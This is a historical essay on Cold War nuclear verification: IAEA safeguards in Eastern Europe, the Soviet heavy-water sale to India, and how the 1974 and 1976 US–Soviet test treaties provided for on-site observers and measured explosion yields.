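East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania brought safeguards agreements with the IAEA into force in 1972. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 but ratified it only in 1975, and Timerbaev writes that the IAEA began applying safeguards in the Euratom countries in practice only in 1978. Moscow's allies thus accepted inspection several years before West Germany, although Morokhov had implied in his talk with Seaborg that they would accept it once West Germany did.

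The inspectors found an industry built almost entirely to Soviet designs. *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Safeguards in the CIS and East-Central Europe* (Fischer 1994) lists the region's plants as of 1992. Bulgaria had six power reactors, Hungary had four and Czechoslovakia had eight. The Czechoslovak firm Škoda built some of these under Soviet licence. East Germany had also run Soviet-designed power reactors before reunification. Poland had only research reactors, and Romania's first power reactors, still under construction in 1992, were Canadian. The Soviet Union had built and fuelled all the research reactors in these countries except one in Romania.

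Safeguards at such a power station consist mostly of counting fuel assemblies. The assemblies arrive finished from the Soviet factory, and inspectors check their number against the shipping papers. The inspectors return when the operator opens the reactor to refuel it, because that is the main opportunity to remove an assembly. They can seal the reactor afterwards and count the used fuel in the pond.

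Used fuel is the sensitive part because it contains plutonium. After about two years in the pond, most of it went back to the Soviet Union. Quester reported in 1972 that Moscow did not intend to let its allies build plants to extract plutonium. They could have it extracted in the Soviet Union, but the plutonium would stay in storage there even though they owned it. Moscow also did not intend to let Poland or Bulgaria acquire nuclear-powered warships, which mattered because the treaty allows a country to take material out of safeguards for that use.

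An ally that wanted a bomb would therefore have had to evade two systems of control. The Soviet Union supplied the fuel, took it back after use, and owned the only plants in the bloc that could turn it into weapons material. The IAEA accounted for the fuel while it was in the allied country. The Soviet system was the stronger barrier because it removed the plutonium from the country altogether. IAEA inspectors stopped tracking each assembly once it was shipped to the Soviet Union, because they could not follow it across the border and had no right to enter Soviet reprocessing plants.

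Moscow needed safeguards in Eastern Europe so that it could demand the same of West Germany, and it probably did not want them for its own protection. The safeguards also gave Western governments some independent assurance about the Warsaw Pact.

The arrangement had practical limits. By 1983 the trade press was reporting that East European countries were adding storage space for used fuel because Soviet reprocessing had slowed. The world depended more on the IAEA's seals and counts the longer the fuel stayed in those countries.

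Most of the allies supported the treaty for the same reason as Moscow. The Czechoslovak delegation went to Geneva in 1962 with instructions to do whatever it took to prevent a West German bomb, and its instructions of November 1967 raised the issue again. Like Moscow, Prague had earlier resisted any verification of a nuclear test ban. Its communist government presumably disliked foreign inspectors just as much in 1967, but it had to accept inspection at home to get inspection in West Germany. The papers that Onderco describes deal far more with German arms than with inspectors.

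Romania was the exception. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and its premier, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, argued with Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin for two days in Moscow in March 1967, while the treaty's safeguards article was still blank. Ceaușescu called the gap a "blank check" for American interference in other countries' nuclear programmes. He also complained that the treaty did not oblige the nuclear powers to disarm or to promise not to attack countries without nuclear weapons. Gromyko said there was no drawback for the socialist countries, but Ceaușescu disagreed.

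Brezhnev insisted that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and NATO, and that Soviet weapons protected everyone present. When he warned that the bomb would spread without a treaty, Maurer answered that at least Romania's hands would not be tied. Maurer said Romania did not intend to make nuclear weapons, mainly because it could not, and might think differently if it could. Brezhnev was plainly irritated. The Soviet Union had been reluctant to share its nuclear technology, so Romania was already looking to the United States for help and resented the Soviet control of the fuel cycle that served as a safeguard.

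In March 1968 Romania refused to join the other Warsaw Pact leaders in endorsing the draft treaty. It then signed the treaty on the first day, and Quester infers that Moscow had applied heavy pressure. Albania, which sided with China, did not accept the treaty in these years.

### Heavy water for India

Article III also barred the Soviet Union from supplying reactors or fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA could inspect the material, even if that country had not joined the treaty. Cuba, which had refused to let inspectors verify the removal of Soviet missiles in 1962, had to sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA in 1980 to receive a Soviet power station.

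The hardest case was India, Moscow's most important friend in Asia. India had refused to sign the treaty, and in May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union responded mildly. India was also short of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Such reactors produce plutonium. India needed about 230 tons of heavy water to start the second reactor at its Rajasthan power station.

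According to Potter, the Soviet Union agreed in September 1976 to sell 200 tons over three years, and it shipped 55 that year. The United States and Canada intervened, though accounts differ on whether this was before or after the first shipment. The major suppliers, including the Soviet Union, were then meeting in London to agree on common rules.

Two conditions were important in the talks that followed. "Pursuit" meant that safeguards would follow the heavy water into any plant where India used it or its products. "Perpetuity" meant that they would remain on a plant after the Soviet water was gone. Without these conditions, India could have run the water through an inspected reactor and then moved it to one that no inspector could enter. One American in the discussions said that the Soviet foreign ministry and atomic energy committee had at first missed several ways around the safeguards.

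India signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 17 November 1977. A contract for 75 more tons of Soviet heavy water followed in December, and one for the last 70 in 1978. But under the agreement, safeguards would start only when India put the Soviet water into the Rajasthan station. Potter suspects that India bought the water partly as insurance and hoped to produce enough of its own to avoid using the Soviet supply and triggering inspections.

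Moscow also did not require the condition that would have mattered most, safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants. It had supported this principle in London but would not impose it alone, and India kept some plants closed to inspectors. Soviet export policy was therefore firm about the goods sold but lenient about the buyer's other nuclear activities. Most suppliers at the time followed roughly the same standard, but it was still a large change for a government that in 1960 had stood with India against safeguards of any kind.

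In January 1982 the Soviet government made its nuclear export rules more formal by issuing a regulation based on the treaty and the London guidelines. Soviet officials also told the Americans that taking back used fuel was their general policy, though they would not say whether it applied to Cuba.

### What it cost Moscow

Cynics said at the time that the Soviet Union had conceded nothing, because no inspector would cross its border. They were right about the most important secrets, since an inspector at a Bulgarian power station learned nothing about where Soviet missiles were or how much Soviet weapons plants produced.

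However, inspectors did enter Soviet-designed reactors, examine Soviet fuel and learn how much each reactor used. They worked for an agency in which the United States had great influence. Moscow had kept such information secret until the mid-1950s. West Germany and Japan complained loudly that inspection would expose their industrial secrets, and the Soviet Union could have made the same complaint.

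Inspections of Soviet-built reactors abroad probably exposed few secrets. Enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies most useful for making bombs, stayed inside the Soviet Union. The reactors abroad were commercial products that foreign customers could study anyway. Finland, a neutral country, fitted its two Soviet power reactors with Western safety equipment, so Western engineers had more reason than any inspector to study the design closely.

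The political disadvantages were larger. Moscow used up influence on Romania and pressed the Arab states to sign the treaty while Israel stayed out. It irritated India and Japan by urging them to join, and the Japanese Communist Party opposed the treaty. Quester points out that the Soviet Union could have acted like France, which hoped nuclear weapons would not spread but left others to take the blame for stopping them. He takes the Soviet willingness to share that blame as evidence that Moscow sincerely opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

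For twenty years Soviet diplomats had argued that inspectors were spies. They also weakened this argument, their best one against inspection, by telling West Germany, India and Brazil that inspection was neither too expensive nor too intrusive for a country with nothing to hide. Timerbaev, who wanted his government to go further, thought the campaign helped it overcome its aversion to inspectors. Any such effect was slow, since the Soviet Union did not sign a safeguards agreement for its own plants until February 1985.

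## Why the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions brought in observers

Leonid Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976, nearly nine years before the Soviet Union signed that safeguards agreement. The treaty committed the Soviet Union to admit American observers to sites on its territory where large engineering projects used several nuclear charges at once. Moscow wanted to keep the right to carry out such projects, and Washington would not agree to them unless its own people could measure each charge on site.

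### The gap in the 1974 treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976. Each side would check the other by national technical means, chiefly distant seismic stations, without inspectors. The two governments also promised to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of a few past tests, so that each could interpret its seismic readings more accurately.

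Moscow had wanted a more generous scheme than a single limit. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the Soviet weapons and defence ministries hoped for a quota of one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kt, and so on for smaller explosions. The Americans would not discuss numbers at that stage. The Soviet delegation also saw that such a complex scheme would need strict monitoring, which it was not ready to accept. A single limit was easier to check from a distance, which was part of its appeal in Moscow.

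The limit applied only to weapon tests, although a nuclear charge for digging a canal works in the same way as a warhead. The negotiators could find no technical way to tell the two apart, so they classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Without a second agreement, a government could explode a 500 kt warhead at a gas field and describe the test as engineering work.

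Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, raised this "loophole" with Andrei Gromyko near the end of the summit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kissinger said that Washington cared a great deal whether a peaceful explosion above 150 kt was really a weapon test, but not below that limit, where the same test would be legal at a test site. Gromyko answered that Moscow was ready to consider an exchange of observers. Kissinger asked what the observers would be allowed to see and how close they could go, saying that otherwise the Russians might put the American inspector "in a dacha in the Crimea". Gromyko replied that they could negotiate those terms later, but he wanted Soviet engineers to be free to continue in the meantime.

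Kissinger refused to ratify the weapons treaty until the two sides had agreed on peaceful explosions. Gromyko feared that the Americans would then delay the second agreement to stop the Soviet programme. They settled on a sentence promising an agreement "at the earliest possible time". This set no formal condition for ratification, but Kissinger made clear that the condition still stood in practice.

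### Why groups of explosions needed observers

Applying the same 150 kt limit to each peaceful explosion removed most of the temptation to cheat, but it did not solve the problem of group explosions, in which engineers fire several charges almost at once, for instance in a row to dig a canal. The treaty defines a group as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that can be linked by a chain of lines no longer than 40 kilometres each.

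A distant seismic station records the combined shock of a group of explosions. If that shock indicates a total of 600 kt, the group could have consisted of five charges of 120 kt, all within the limit, or of one illegal charge of 500 kt and another of 100 kt. Only instruments close to each charge could distinguish the two cases.

Even a single explosion was harder to measure away from the test sites, because the other side had no earlier explosions in the same rock to compare it with. Kissinger told Gromyko that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The Americans believed at the time that four to six Soviet peaceful explosions had exceeded 150 kt in the previous three years. Timerbaev puts the larger ones in the whole programme at 80 to 140 kt. If he is right, the American estimates were too high, which is the kind of error Kissinger described.

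The two governments could have avoided the problem by banning groups with a total yield above 150 kt. This would have suited the United States, but it would have ended Soviet hopes of digging canals with rows of large charges. The treaty instead allows larger groups only if the other side can identify and measure every charge, which is why it requires observers for those groups. For peaceful explosions in general, the United States was prepared to rely much more on distant instruments and exchanged data.

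### Whose explosions the observers would have watched

By 1974 the United States had lost interest in peaceful explosions. Timerbaev counts 27 American explosions, using 35 charges, from 1961 to 1973. The largest was 105 kt. The programme's director had told him that the economic returns were small and that explosions scattered around the country could harm the environment. On the day of the signing, Fred Iklé, director of the American disarmament agency, said that no more peaceful explosions were scheduled, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Fred Ikle* (1976).

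The Soviet programme was larger and still growing. Paul Warnke, Iklé's successor, told senators in July 1977 that the Soviet Union had carried out about 40 peaceful explosions in 13 years. About half had served the oil and gas industry, a third had sent shock waves deep into the earth to study its structure, and five had dug craters for water projects. Warnke also gave an average of five explosions a year, which would make about 65 over that period, so his figures were rough. Timerbaev counts 124 explosions, using 135 charges, between 1965 and 1988.

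The treaty gave both countries the same right to send observers, but only the Soviet Union was likely to receive them. Timerbaev admits that the talks were really about limiting Soviet explosions. He thought this was justified because a government could disguise a weapon test as a peaceful explosion.

But few Soviet explosions would have qualified for a visit. If 124 explosions used 135 charges, no more than about ten of them can have used more than one charge. One of these, a 1971 canal-digging experiment in the Perm region, used three charges of 15 kt, or 45 kt in all, far below the level at which observers had a right to attend. That right mattered mainly for projects that Soviet engineers still hoped to carry out. The most ambitious was a canal to stabilise the level of the Caspian Sea.

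### The talks, October 1974 to April 1976

The negotiators met in Moscow for six rounds over eighteen months. Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador, led the US delegation, and Igor Morokhov led the Soviet one. Morokhov, who had talked to Glenn Seaborg about West Germany in 1966, was now a deputy minister in the department that made Soviet nuclear weapons. Kissinger regarded him as the man behind the peaceful explosions.

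The Americans wanted to ensure that peaceful explosions did not yield military benefits that the 1974 treaty denied, that each side could verify this, and that the new agreement complied with earlier treaties. The first round, in October and November 1974, went badly for them. The Soviet delegation wanted no limit on the size or number of peaceful explosions, citing the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to share their benefits with other countries. It also backed away from Gromyko's offer. According to the State Department's *Telegram 178 From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, Morokhov could not say whether his government still favoured observers.

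The Soviet delegation instead wanted a broad agreement on cooperation, with joint projects and exchanges of specialists, and would discuss observers only as part of that. In the State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Stoessel reported that the delegation was full of people committed to peaceful explosions, and that a balanced agreement might depend on involving Soviet political leaders.

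In the second round, in February and March 1975, the Soviet side accepted the three American aims. It also proposed allowing groups of contained explosions, those that stay underground, to exceed the limit for a single explosion in total, provided that each charge could be measured. This became the basis of the eventual bargain. According to *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State*, the Soviets now also seemed willing to accept observers, whom they preferred to call "representatives", at some explosions if the treaty presented this as cooperation. *Telegram 4245 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that Georgi Korniyenko, a senior Soviet diplomat, told Stoessel that good news from the talks would help in May, when countries that had renounced nuclear weapons were to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

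Washington then took the matter above the delegations, sending a private note that proposed a limit of 150 kt on each individual explosion and offered to let groups of explosions reach a megaton. Moscow accepted the basic approach shortly before Gromyko met Kissinger in Geneva in July 1975. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt report in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the Soviet side would now admit observers to any peaceful explosion above 150 kt if the other country wanted to send them. This change was decisive because the host would no longer choose whether observers came.

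The two sides still had to agree on how far the right would extend.

| | Soviet proposal, July 1975 | American position, September 1975 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single explosion | 150 kt, with a few larger ones for excavation | 150 kt | 150 kt |
| Largest group, in total | 2,000 kt | 1,000 kt | 1,500 kt |
| Observers from 100 to 150 kt | If the host agrees | If the other side wants them | If both sides agree |
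| Observers above 150 kt | If the other side wants them | If the other side wants them | If the other side wants them |

The limit on groups of explosions was exactly halfway between the two proposals. Moscow could still refuse observers below 150 kilotons, so observers were guaranteed access only to the groups that distant instruments could not measure.

### The search for larger single explosions

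The hardest dispute to settle was over single explosions above 150 kt. Soviet engineers wanted charges of several hundred kilotons, preferably 500, for the Caspian canal. American officials at first looked for a compromise. In June 1975 Kissinger advised Ford, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that the United States could reluctantly accept 250 kt for excavation if observers could collect radioactive samples near the site. Iklé opposed any exception to the 150 kt limit, and Kissinger's staff expected strong criticism in the Senate.

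The main difficulty was that observers could not stop the host from learning from its own explosion. They could confirm that a 500 kt charge had dug a canal, but the host would still find out how a 500 kt device performed, which the 1974 treaty was meant to prevent. Letting observers examine the device would have exposed weapon secrets, so the 1976 treaty forbids it. At the summit Kissinger had suggested that each country supply the charges for the other's projects. This would at least have stopped a host from testing its own designs, but he predicted, surely correctly, that Gromyko would not accept.

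The treaty therefore has no exceptions, and in it the parties promise only to consider larger explosions later. The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that the negotiators had tried hard to find a safe way to allow larger explosions but had failed. Moscow may have found the lack of exceptions easier to accept because it could still use groups of smaller charges for excavation.

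It was doubtful whether the Soviet Union could lawfully carry out the projects most likely to bring observers. The partial test ban of 1963 forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, and nuclear excavation throws earth into the air. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 297*, American studies had found no apparent way to carry out a major excavation within that rule.

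Moscow also got less cooperation than it had asked for. In the treaty, the two governments promised to develop cooperation, but they had not agreed on any specific form. They did agree on a neutral name for the visitors, whom the protocol calls "designated personnel".

### The claim of a first on Soviet soil

The State Department told America's allies before the signing that the treaty was a "singular breakthrough" because the Soviet Union had agreed for the first time to on-site observation on its territory. The Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a fact sheet for the public, described an arrangement that Moscow had "never before permitted on its soil".

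The first version is accurate for signed arms control agreements. Americans had inspected Soviet bases in Antarctica, but those were not on Soviet territory, and inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty went to Moscow's allies. Earlier Soviet offers to admit inspectors at home had never become agreements. The public version is slightly overstated, because Moscow had so far permitted inspection on its own territory only in writing.

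The 1976 treaty's provisions for observers were unusually detailed. Iklé said that the two countries were no longer arguing about whether to have observers and had worked through what their presence would involve. The Outer Space Treaty had left such questions open, and the Seabed Treaty had left them to later agreement. The negotiators of the 1976 treaty specified where the Americans could go, what they could measure and when, so that a host would have fewer excuses to obstruct them.

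### What senators thought the right was worth

Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, but its Foreign Relations Committee didn't hold hearings until a year later, when the new president, Jimmy Carter, requested them. Carter wanted a comprehensive ban on nuclear explosions, and his officials presented the treaties as a step towards it in the committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

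Warnke argued in favor of the observers, saying the treaty established a principle that Moscow had long resisted, that national technical means and exchanged data were sometimes insufficient. Negotiators could adapt the procedures for a comprehensive test ban, and the Soviet officials who had worked them out were now negotiating that ban. Philip Habib of the State Department added that Moscow had given up its original position that peaceful explosions should not be regulated at all.

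Senator Clifford Case doubted that the inspections would ever take place. He asked whether the Soviet Union would undertake a project that brought in Americans, and suggested that the useful gain was the information about terrain. Warnke said he could not guess, but that Moscow would have to admit observers or give up the large projects, and he would prefer the latter. This was a reasonable defence of the treaty as a limit on explosions, but it conceded much of Case's point. If the requirement to admit observers discouraged the projects, Americans would gain no experience of inspecting Soviet sites.

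Senator Frank Church worried that the treaty would give other countries an excuse to develop a bomb. India had called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and the next country could now say that it was following superpower practice. Warnke replied that India had acted when there were no restraints on peaceful explosions, and that some restraint was better than none. Habib argued that the treaty weakened the excuse, because by setting the same limit for peaceful explosions and weapons tests, the superpowers acknowledged that peaceful explosions could have military value.

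Church and John Glenn also thought 150 kt, which Glenn called "a big boom", was too high to restrain weapons development much. Case pointed out that the Arms Control Association sided with Warnke but the Federation of American Scientists opposed the treaties. Warnke admitted that he had at first reacted much as the opponents did, fearing that the treaties would become a substitute for a comprehensive ban. The critics seem to have been right that the military effect was modest. Warnke's precedent on observers had some value even if nobody used it, since Moscow could no longer say that it would never accept foreign observers at home, though an unused precedent could not show how Soviet officials would treat those observers.

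### Fourteen years without ratification

Church said he would vote for both treaties, and Glenn expected to do the same, so Senate hostility does not explain the first delay. Carter was focused on a comprehensive ban, which, according to earlier histories summarised by Leonard (2017), he set out to negotiate as soon as he took office in January 1977. Warnke wanted the Senate to approve the two treaties in the meantime, but they must have seemed less urgent once a full ban was under discussion.

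The talks on a full test ban also made the rules for peaceful explosions look temporary. Kokeyev and Androsov write that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed on a moratorium on peaceful explosions until they found a way to exclude military benefits. This was a large concession by the Soviet government, which had fought to keep its programme. But the United States broke off the talks in November 1980, and the moratorium never took effect.

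By then the obstacle was verification of the 1974 treaty. Both governments said they were respecting the 150 kt limit, but each sometimes suspected the other of exceeding it. According to a list Timerbaev kept, between 1976 and early 1985 Washington sent 13 inquiries about possible breaches and received eight from Moscow. He attributes many of them to geology. The hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits a stronger signal than the rock in Nevada, so a legal Soviet test could register as too large on American instruments. Timerbaev was defending his own side's record, but a difference in rock does have this effect. American critics concluded that distant measurement was not good enough and wanted stricter checks before ratification. Kokeyev and Androsov simply blame the American position.

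The delay also postponed the use of observers, because the treaty on peaceful explosions could enter into force only together with the 1974 treaty. Kissinger had first linked the two to make sure that Moscow accepted limits on peaceful explosions. Because of this link, doubts about the 1974 treaty, which did not provide for observers, now blocked the 1976 treaty as well. The two governments signed new verification protocols for both treaties on 1 June 1990. The Senate then gave its approval, and the treaties entered into force on 11 December, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

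The right of access in the 1976 text was therefore never binding in its original form. Until the treaty took effect in 1990, the two governments kept to the limit on yields, but this informal understanding gave neither a right to send people to the other's sites. The Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988, and no American is known to have observed a Soviet peaceful explosion under the 1976 terms.

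## How observers would have measured a Soviet explosion

The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, signed with the treaty, set the rules for American observers at Soviet engineering explosions. The rules had to let one country measure the power of the other's nuclear charges without learning how the charges worked.

### The bands of planned yield

The higher the planned total yield, the more checking the country carrying out the explosion had to accept. No single charge could exceed 150 kt, so any larger total meant a group explosion.

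| Planned total yield | How the other side could check | Observers' main stay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 kt | Data from the host and its own distant instruments | None |
| Over 100 and up to 150 kt | The same, plus observers if both sides thought them necessary to confirm the yield | From 5 days before the charge went into the ground until 2 days after it was safe to return |
| Over 150 and up to 500 kt | Observers by right, who could measure each charge | From 20 days before until 5 days after |
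| Over 500 and up to 1,500 kt | The same, plus a temporary network of seismic stations around the site | From 20 days before until 8 days after |

The host had to give notice of every explosion, however small, stating its purpose, date and total yield, its location to within four kilometres, and the type of rock. Above 50 kt it also had to give the yield, depth and relative position of every charge. Above 75 kt it had to add a detailed description of the geology, and above 100 kt a map of the area and an explanation of the purpose of each installation on the site. In an emergency, presumably something like a burning gas well, the host could give as little as 30 days' notice if the total yield was no more than 100 kt.

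Most Soviet projects would have fallen in the lowest band. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions with 128 charges, slightly fewer than Timerbaev does. He gives a range of 0.01 to 140 kt for the charges, with the vast majority between 2 and 20 kt. For explosions of that size, the United States would have received a few pages of data and sent no observers.

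The State Department told America's allies that the checks were proportional to the opportunity for evading the 150 kt limit on each charge. A host that announced 90 kt would have to exceed that figure by two thirds to break the limit, and distant seismic stations, helped by the data on the rock, had a fair chance of detecting the excess. A host that announced 140 kt was already close to the limit. Observers at such an explosion could confirm the geology, which made the distant measurement more accurate, but they could not measure the yield themselves.

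In a group explosion, the host could cheat without changing the total yield by making one charge larger and the others smaller. Groups with a total yield above 150 kt therefore needed an instrument beside each charge.

The Soviet Union could also have buried an undeclared charge with one of the largest groups. A hidden charge of 200 kt beneath a declared group of 1,300 kt would add only about 15 percent to the total. The instruments beside the declared charges would miss it, because each measured only its own charge. Observers could therefore set up seismic stations within 15 kilometres of the charges to count the separate explosions when a group exceeded 500 kt. They could install five more stations than there were charges.

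### Three plans under the rules

The protocol set a minimum depth for every charge, where *Y* is the planned yield in kilotons:

*minimum depth in metres = 30 × Y^(1/3.4)*

For 120 kt, *Y^(1/3.4)* is about 4.09, so the charge had to lie at least 123 metres down. Doubling the yield increases the minimum depth by only about 23 percent. The minimum was shallow compared with the roughly 650 metres usual for American weapon tests near 150 kt, and it allowed explosions for excavation.

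Suppose Soviet engineers had planned a single charge of 120 kt. It would have been legal if buried at least 123 metres deep. Because the yield was between 100 and 150 kt, American observers could have attended only if Moscow agreed, and even then they could not have lowered an instrument into the hole to measure the yield.

Three charges of 120 kt, fired as a group, would total 360 kt. Each would be under the limit for a single charge and would need the same minimum depth of 123 metres. At that total, the Americans could insist on attending and measuring every charge, but they could not set up a seismic network. If the engineers fired the charges ten seconds apart, the treaty would treat them as three single explosions, and observers would again need Soviet consent. This loophole was limited because the gap would help distant stations measure each explosion separately.

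A group of four 140 kt charges would total 560 kt, which would put it in the highest band. Each charge would have to be at least 128 metres deep. The Americans could measure all four and set up as many as nine seismic stations.

Groups above 500 kt also had to satisfy an awkwardly worded rule, best read as meaning that no more than five of their charges could be 50 kt or smaller. Read literally, it limited the whole group to five charges of that size, which could total only 250 kt, so no group above 500 kt could comply. The plan for four charges of 140 kt passes because all four are larger than 50 kt. The protocol gives no reason for the rule, but a large number of small explosions might have made an undeclared one harder to pick out.

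### How a crushed cable gives the yield

For groups above 150 kt, the protocol based its yield measurement on the speed of the shock wave near each charge. Lamb (1988) explains the physics in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. The explosion turns the charge and the nearest rock into a bubble of very hot gas. The expanding bubble drives a shock wave outward, at first much faster than sound travels through the rock. A more powerful explosion drives a faster wave, so the front travels further in a given time.

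To follow the shock front, engineers run an electrical cable up the hole from near the charge to the surface. As the shock wave advances, it crushes the cable and short-circuits it at the front. Instruments on the surface repeatedly measure the length of undamaged cable. An analyst can use these lengths and the layout of the hole to calculate how far the front was from the charge at each moment.

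The Ford Presidential Library fact sheet names one such instrument, SLIFER, which made the cable part of an oscillating electrical circuit whose frequency changed as the cable grew shorter. A better system was already in development. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory began work in 1975 on a device for verifying the two test treaties, according to *Explosive Performance Measurements on Large, Multiple-Hole Arrays* (McKown, Eilers and Williams, 1995). It sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their echoes from the crushed end. The explosion destroyed only the cable. The device could later also monitor rows of ordinary explosives, and in one row of twelve holes it showed that the eleventh charge had not burned properly.

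Analysts then compared the distances with a formula based on earlier American tests:

*R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475*

Here *R* is the distance of the front from the centre in metres, *W* the yield in kilotons and *t* the time in milliseconds. The formula works for only a few milliseconds, while the wave is still strong enough to make rock behave like a fluid. One millisecond after firing, the calculated distance is 15.1 metres for a 150 kt charge and 17.1 metres for a 300 kt charge.

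The method therefore had to detect a doubling of the yield from a difference of about two metres. Lamb calculates that near the 150 kt limit, a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimated yield by about 50 kt. The later Los Alamos device could locate the crushed end of the cable to within about five centimetres, so the greater risk was a mistake about the cable's position relative to the charge.

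Much of the protocol's technical detail was meant to prevent such errors. The host had to disclose the shape of each hole, the length of the canister that held the charge, and any sizeable cavities nearby. The lower end of the cable had to be a set distance from the bottom of the canister, about 15 metres for a 120 kt charge. The host then had to fill the hole around the cable with material at least 70 percent as dense as the surrounding rock. Otherwise energy might shoot up the hole and crush the cable before the shock wave in the rock arrived.

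Charges in a group also had to be placed and timed so that none disturbed the measurement of another. In a row of 120 kt charges in separate holes, each had to be at least 49 metres from the cables that measured the others. If the charges were 200 metres apart, they had to go off within about 25 milliseconds of one another, so that each cable finished measuring before the shock from a neighbouring charge reached it.

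### From first notice to departure

Preparations for a group explosion above 150 kt would have taken at least six months. The protocol set its main deadlines by counting back from the day the host began placing the charges in the ground.

| Days before | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 180 | The host announced the purpose, place, date, total yield and type of rock |
| 150 | The visiting side said whose equipment it would use and, if it chose its own, supplied a sample set |
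| 90 | The host returned the sample set |
| 60 | The host gave details of each charge, its canister, its hole and the surrounding rock |
| 35 | Two identical sets of the visitors' equipment arrived under seal |
| 30 | The host gave precise coordinates for the holes |
| 20 | Observers could begin their main stay and had to have their equipment |

Two days before the explosion, the host had to announce the firing time of each charge to the second. It had to report the actual times and yields within 90 days, and the other side could ask questions for a year. If the host changed its plan in a way that required more checking, for instance from two charges of 70 kt to two of 80 kt, it had to wait another 90 days before firing unless both sides agreed on an earlier date.

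The number of observers allowed depended on their task. To check the geology, the visiting side could send three more people than there were holes. To measure yields and watch the preparations, it could send seven more than there were charges, or ten more if they were also running a seismic network. For a group of three 120 kt charges in separate holes, it could have sent six people for the geology and ten for the other work. For four 140 kt charges in separate holes, the limits would have been seven and, with a seismic network, fourteen.

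The geologists might arrive well before the others, because their work depended on when the host drilled. They could examine Soviet records and rock samples from the holes. They could also watch one of four procedures, such as drilling the deepest part of a hole or removing samples from its walls. The host chose the procedure, but in the three that involved taking samples, the observers decided where the samples came from.

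The later team could watch the host lower each charge and fill the hole. From then until everyone left for the firing, the observers had a right to an unobstructed view of the entrance, which would have made it difficult to secretly add another charge. They could not stay in the evacuated area but could return at the same time as the host's staff.

At an explosion between 100 and 150 kt, observers could visit only the installations connected with it and the sites of the work they were checking. At a group explosion with a larger total yield, they could also visit other places within ten kilometres of any charge (about 314 square kilometres around a single hole) to see whether the surroundings fitted the stated purpose. They had to use agreed routes, and the host could send its own people along.

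The observers would have had some idea of what to look for. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two governments ruled out using a peaceful explosion to develop nuclear charges, or connecting it to equipment needed only for weapon tests. American weapon tests in the 1980s had about 50 to 250 pipes and cables running up the hole. A similar number at a Soviet canal project would have been hard to explain as part of a peaceful explosion.

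Observers had many of the legal protections of diplomats. Soviet police could not arrest them or search their papers and living quarters. They were expected to respect Soviet law where it did not interfere with their work. Their own government paid for their travel, food and lodging, and the Soviet side had to give them a way to communicate with that government.

### Who supplied and checked the instruments

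The visiting side could use its own measuring equipment or the host's. If it used the host's, Soviet technicians would install and run it in front of the observers, who would receive copies of the data. American observers would presumably have preferred their own equipment, but Fred Iklé, the American disarmament chief, told reporters at the White House that the Soviet side feared the instruments might contain bugs for espionage. A U.S. Department of State account lists custody of the equipment among the differences that remained late in the talks.

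The two sides solved the problem much as two children share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses.

1. The Americans lent the Soviet side a complete set of the yield-measuring equipment, with its design information, for up to two months of study.
2. They then delivered two more sets, identical to the first, in sealed containers.
3. The Soviet side chose which set the observers would use and could take the other away to examine until 30 days after the explosion.
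4. Soviet staff added their own seals to the chosen set and carried it to the site, where the observers took charge of it or both sides locked it in agreed storage.

If the Americans had hidden a bug in one of the two sets, Soviet engineers would have had an even chance of receiving that set, and bugging both would have made it certain that they received a bugged one. The seals and the observers' custody also protected the Americans by preventing Soviet technicians from secretly altering the equipment that would measure the Soviet explosion.

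A similar precaution applied after the explosion. Each set contained two recorders, which ran at the same time. Once both sides had copies of the data, they chose one recorder by lot for the observers to take home. The host could keep the other, along with the rest of the equipment, for up to 30 days and check whether it had recorded anything besides the shock wave.

The observers could bring their own geological tools, which the host had a right to examine. The host supplied binoculars, surveying instruments and short-range radios, all built to the observers' specifications.

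The visiting side provided instant cameras, but the host's staff took the pictures. An observer told them what to photograph and when, and could demand another picture immediately if the first was not what he had asked for. Each side kept a copy of each picture. The permitted subjects included the outside of the buildings, the rock samples, the measuring equipment and the lowering of the charges. When not in use, the cameras stayed in agreed storage.

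### What observers could not learn

Observers could not look inside the canister that held a charge, either directly or with instruments. They also had no access to the firing equipment or to any document describing the charge's design. The protocol forbade the host to keep such documents where they would get in the observers' way, so the host could not use them to close off the site.

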